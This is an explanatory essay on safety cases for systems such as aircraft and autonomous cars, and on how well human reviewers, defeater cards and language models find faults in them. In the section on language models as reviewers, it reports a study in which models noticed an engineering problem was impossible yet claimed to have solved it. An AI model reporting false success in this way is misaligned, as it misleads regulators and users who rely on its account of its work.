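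The Nimrod case is therefore strong evidence that a worthless safety case can win approval. It is weaker evidence that reviewers can't find a safety case's faults, because the reviewer barely examined this one. In a later speech, *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) described wider problems with military safety cases, including obscure language, little input from the people who operated the equipment, and audits that checked only the process. The Nimrod review recommended renaming them "risk cases". According to Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's procurement body, the review also led to the creation of an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority.

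### Whether arguing for safety makes people overlook danger

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem is more basic than careless work. Her 2011 paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, argues that asking people to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. A team asked to show that the pedestrian detector works at night will collect good night-time scores, and is less likely to look for an unlit lane to test it in than a team asked to find out how the car could kill someone. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

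MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a further concern, a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and have little time left to make it safe.

Some practitioners report a different experience. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a 2014 reply to Leveson on a mailing list for safety engineers, reports no systematic bias among assessors who worked with safety cases. It says some companies presented the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities, who don't require a safety case, and to regulators who do. This is one person's experience, but the point is fair, because a manufacturer wants approval under any system. A developer working to meet DO-178C's objectives has the same motive to stop looking once the evidence seems good enough.

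*Assurance Cases and Prescriptive Software Safety Certification* (Hawkins, Habli and colleagues, 2013) compares how a developer would justify the software for an aircraft's wheel brakes with a written argument and by following aviation's prescribed objectives. It concludes that the two approaches complement each other. The prescribed objectives draw on long experience of what good evidence looks like, and the argument links that evidence to the hazards of the particular aircraft. But the researchers had helped develop safety cases, and they made the comparison themselves, without giving the two sets of documents to reviewers and counting the faults each group found.

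York's own researchers acknowledge that little such evidence exists. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They found that the main study of whether safety cases work relied on earlier literature and interviews with people who use them, and that reports from big projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes". They respond that most other safety activities also lack good evidence, so critics and supporters should both ask whether, and where, safety cases do better than the alternatives.

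### Two reviewers, 29 faults

The most informative study of real safety arguments, *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, is now 20 years old. The team chose three public safety cases, which covered flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe, storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay, and managing all of Europe's airspace as one system. Two of the researchers read each case separately and marked all the reasoning they thought faulty, then compared notes and agreed on which faults were real.

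| Safety case | Pages reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 9 | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Waste store | 22 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The overlap in the first row is small partly because the reviewers recorded a repeated fault differently. The argument used one bad inference repeatedly, and Reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few times while Reviewer B marked every instance. But of the other faults, A found ten and B found three, with none in common. Working alone, Reviewer A would have missed 14 of the 29 faults and Reviewer B 11, and the lack of overlap suggests that a third reviewer would have found more.

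Many of the faults were simple. One claim in the vertical separation case was that there was enough direct evidence to show that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three of the four supporting statements established only that someone had specified parts of the training. The equivalent mistake for the pedestrian detector would be to cite the labelling instructions as evidence that the labels are correct. In the airspace case, both reviewers noticed that the argument assumed Europe was safe if each region was safe, and left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region.

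Greenwell and colleagues then listed 33 fallacies, in eight groups, for reviewers to look for. Neither reviewer was an expert in air traffic or nuclear waste, and they judged only the reasoning. They could spot a conclusion that didn't follow from the evidence, but they were less likely to notice a hazard that a safety case's authors had never thought of. An expert might be better at noticing missing hazards but worse at spotting faulty reasoning, since an expert can fill a gap in the argument from memory without noticing it.

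### One doubt about the night scenes

The usual remedy for confirmation bias is to make searching for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the safety case, part of the job. The easiest defeaters to miss are reasons to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, because the evidence may be accurate and the claim true even when the evidence doesn't support it.

Suppose the pedestrian detector's operational design domain (ODD) covers British roads by day and night. In the safety case, the developer claims that the test data represents the ODD, and cites a report in which the detector missed 3% of pedestrians after dark. A reviewer reads the collection log and finds that all the night scenes came from one city, which has bright white street lamps. The 3% figure may be correct for that city, but it is poor evidence of how the detector performs in towns with dim orange lamps.

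The developer could remove the doubt by testing the detector at night in five more places with different lighting. It should set the pass mark beforehand, say a miss rate below 7% in every place, and include enough pedestrians to measure that rate. If the detector missed 3 of 100 pedestrians in a town, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.6% to 8.5%, so the true rate could still exceed 7%. Nine misses in 300 would give an upper limit of about 5.6%, which is below the pass mark. Each pedestrian must be a different person in a different scene.

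If the car misses 30 of 300 in one town, the doubt was justified and the developer has to repair the detector. If the developer can't collect the new scenes in time, it has to change the claim. It could restrict night driving to the first city or exclude darkness from the ODD. Limiting the car's speed at night might reduce the harm from a miss, but the developer would need separate evidence for that.

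Even a successful test leaves some doubt. All five places might be towns, in which case the results would provide little evidence about how the car performs in a village with no street lamps. The developer should record this doubt, decide who will monitor it once the cars are on the road, and state what result would require a reassessment. A regulator may still accept the car, knowing that this doubt remains.

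### Assurance 2.0 and defeater cards

In 2020, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in critical software, proposed building the whole safety case around this kind of search. In their method, Assurance 2.0, the people writing the case must look for defeaters from the start, explain why each step of the argument is valid, and record both the doubts they have answered and those that remain. The goal is a case so thoroughly challenged that no realistic new doubt would change the decision.

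They also judge evidence by how well it distinguishes a claim from its opposite. Suppose an engineer thinks the detector is equally likely to work at night everywhere or only in the first city. Either kind of detector would have a 95% chance of passing the original test, because all the scenes came from that city, so a pass leaves the engineer's confidence that the detector works everywhere at 50%. Now suppose that a detector that works everywhere would also have a 95% chance of passing the five-town test, but one that works only in the first city would have a 5% chance. A pass would then raise the engineer's confidence to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05), or 95%.

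The weakness is that somebody has to estimate the 5%. If the true figure were 30%, because the towns had similar lamps, the same pass would justify only 76% confidence. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway reviewed methods for calculating confidence and knew of little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. Most of the methods' inventors had offered an example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment. Even without exact numbers, comparing the two tests is useful because it shows that more scenes from the first city would add almost nothing.

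Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, offer a standard form for recording each doubt, modelled partly on model cards. They surveyed 46 papers, drew up 16 things that a record should contain, and arranged them under six questions. A card for the night scenes might contain:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | The claim that the test data represents the ODD is in doubt because all night scenes came from one city. Source: the collection log. |
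| Why? | The detector may depend on bright white lamps. A missed pedestrian could die. |
| Who? | A test engineer who took no part in collecting the data |
| When? | Found before release. Applies whenever the car drives after dark elsewhere. |
| Where? | The camera and detector, on roads with other lighting or none |
| How? | Test in five more places. Until then, no night driving outside the first city. Remaining doubt: unlit villages. |

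The card also has a version number, a date and a status, such as "open" or "mitigated". Gohar and colleagues found that several defeaters in published work amounted to "Unless it doesn't work". The questions make it hard to write such a vague entry.

One of the paper's own examples shows how a card can help a critic. The card describes a drone whose sensors sometimes disagree about whether there is an obstacle ahead. It lists delays of more than 1.5 seconds as a violation of a two-second limit, which makes sense only if other delays are added to them. It also reports the problem in two of eight test flights but, further down, in 15% of 100 missions. Both discrepancies may have good explanations, but the card gives a reviewer enough detail to ask about them.

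No one has yet measured whether the cards help. Gohar and colleagues tried them on the drone and on a molecular device, published twelve more, and left user studies to future work. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer fills a safety case with minor, easily answered doubts and leaves out the serious ones. A regulator that judged safety cases by the number of cards would reward this practice.

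### Language models as reviewers

Language models could read a 500-page safety case without tiring, and researchers have been testing them as reviewers and sources of defeaters. The first difficulty is that people disagree about what makes a good defeater. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) analysed the scores two safety experts gave 171 AI-generated defeaters for a car's cruise control and for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. The experts scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on how well it explained what was wrong, where, and why.

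For the "why" scores on the cruise control, the experts agreed on 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. Given how often each expert used each score, they would have agreed on 57% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was −0.02. The highest kappa for any of the scores was 0.44. Rohlinger and colleagues also trained a program to rate defeaters, and it matched the experts' ratings fairly well. But the program learned from two people's scores, so it can't show which of them was right. Neither the scores nor the program showed whether the systems had these flaws.

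Yu and colleagues asked four models from 2024 and early 2025 to review four assurance cases, and collected 960 reviews. The models found real gaps. DeepSeek-R1, for example, found that the case for a drug infusion pump included no evidence for its claim that overdoses had been dealt with. But the models also referred to parts of the argument that did not exist, and failed to list all the duplicate labels when told to. Their ratings of the same cases agreed about as often as chance would predict. The study doesn't give a detection rate, because Yu and colleagues had no list of true faults to compare the reviews with. Instead, one of the researchers rated how informative, coherent and useful each review was. The cases were also small, with 24 to 76 elements each.

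In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, written for NASA, Graydon and Lehman (2025) examined 14 works and found that none had shown the models to be effective. In one study, a model fully identified more than half of the known defeaters for 58 statements about the Large Hadron Collider. But the examples in such studies came from papers published before the models' training ended, so the models may have been reproducing their training data. Graydon and Lehman also point out that nobody knows how well people can check a model's review of a safety case, which is a different task from reviewing the case themselves. They suggest comparing the models with cheaper alternatives, such as giving human reviewers a checklist of common defeaters.

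A study from another field comes closer to a proper test, because its authors planted the flaws. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) tested a system built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 33 altered descriptions of climate-policy research. The system caught 86% to 91% of the flaws visible in the text, but only 45% of those created by deleting a passage. For the six deletions it missed, it answered "unknown" rather than approving the work, which would at least tell a human where to look.

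The difference matters because the worst faults in a safety case are often omissions. The Nimrod's safety case missed key dangers, and the detector's safety case would be unlikely to mention that all the night footage came from one city.

Newer models are much more capable, so these results are a poor guide to how well they would do. But *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), which tested recent models, including Anthropic's Opus 5, on engineering problems with planted flaws, found that a model can notice that a problem is impossible and still report that it has solved it. A regulator that used such a model would have to read its working as well as its conclusion. Lee and colleagues propose a "Validator", a tool that would help government reviewers check that a safety case is complete and consistent and that its evidence is authentic. Its developers would need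 to show how many planted faults it finds and how many false alarms it raises.

### What regulators are able to review

In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of Britain, the United States and Canada published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It advises developers to consider how much harm an AI failure could do and how independently the AI acts, and to keep using established nuclear engineering practice. It also recognises that the probability of an AI component failing is hard to quantify. A designer can respond by assuming that the component will fail and adding a conventional safeguard, as at Sizewell B. The safeguard also makes the reviewer's job easier, because a missed flaw in the network does less damage if a simple, independent system backs it up.

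Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, worked with real products in the pilot of its AI Airlock, which reported in 2025. They included a tool that drafts the conclusions of radiology reports, one that answers doctors' questions from official guidelines, one that predicts risks for people with chronic lung disease, and one that monitors other AI products in hospitals. Reviewers faced questions they couldn't settle by reading a file. For example, two good radiologists may word the same conclusion differently, so the assessors first had to consider what would count as an error. The pilot pointed to a need for clearer guidance on explanations, invented facts in AI output, and monitoring after release. But it covered only a handful of products, and each received far more attention than a regulator could give to every application.

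A shortage of skilled staff may be what limits reviewers most. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, interviewed regulators for a 2022 report and found shortages of AI knowledge and skills. In 2024 the British government announced £10 million to help regulators build that expertise. In the United States, the FDA dismissed some of its medical device reviewers in February 2025, including people who worked on AI, and asked many of them back within days. The same month, the Washington Post reported that NHTSA was losing nearly half of a small team that dealt with automated vehicles.

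These reports are a year or more old, and they give staff numbers but no measure of skill. The York researchers say the known weaknesses of the method include a lack of training and a skills gap between the people who write safety cases and those who assess them. A larger staff would help only if it included people who could recognise problems such as a test set drawn from one city.

### A trial with planted faults

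Researchers could measure how well reviewers find faults by giving them safety cases that contain known ones. SMIRK's safety case would be a good start because it is public and already has two faults, the unexplained change of a limit from 1% to 3% and the missing check on the construction worker. The researchers could add others, such as a test report for the wrong version of the network, or delete the line that excludes darkness from the ODD. Reviewers would not know how many faults there were, and some would get a version with nothing added so that the researchers could also count false alarms.

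The trial could then compare ways of working. One group might receive the argument alone and another the argument with all the evidence, while others could have defeater cards, a prescriptive checklist or help from a language model. The researchers would need about 97 independent observations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between finding 40% of the faults and finding 60%. If each reviewer looked for ten faults, about 20 reviewers per group would be safer than ten, because some reviewers are better than others and so one person's ten results are not independent. A regulator or a large manufacturer could afford a trial of that size.

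Such a trial wouldn't show that better reviews prevent accidents. To test that, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins sketch a longer study comparing software safety cases with detailed hazard logs and with DO-178C's records, and counting safety events over five years of operation. They expect a clear argument to matter little for conventional wheel-braking software and more for a system that taxis an aircraft by itself. They admit that the study would be expensive and that companies would have to give researchers access to their projects.

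Regulators could also routinely plant faults in safety cases. Airports already do something similar with baggage scanners, which occasionally show the operator a false image of a weapon in a real bag and record whether the operator spots it. A regulator that put an altered page into a few files each year, and told the reviewer before any decision was issued, would know how often its reviewers caught planted faults. If single reviewers found 60% of the faults, three working independently would find about 94%, assuming all the faults were equally hard to spot. If all three missed the same kind of omission, the regulator would learn that it needed a different kind of reviewer.
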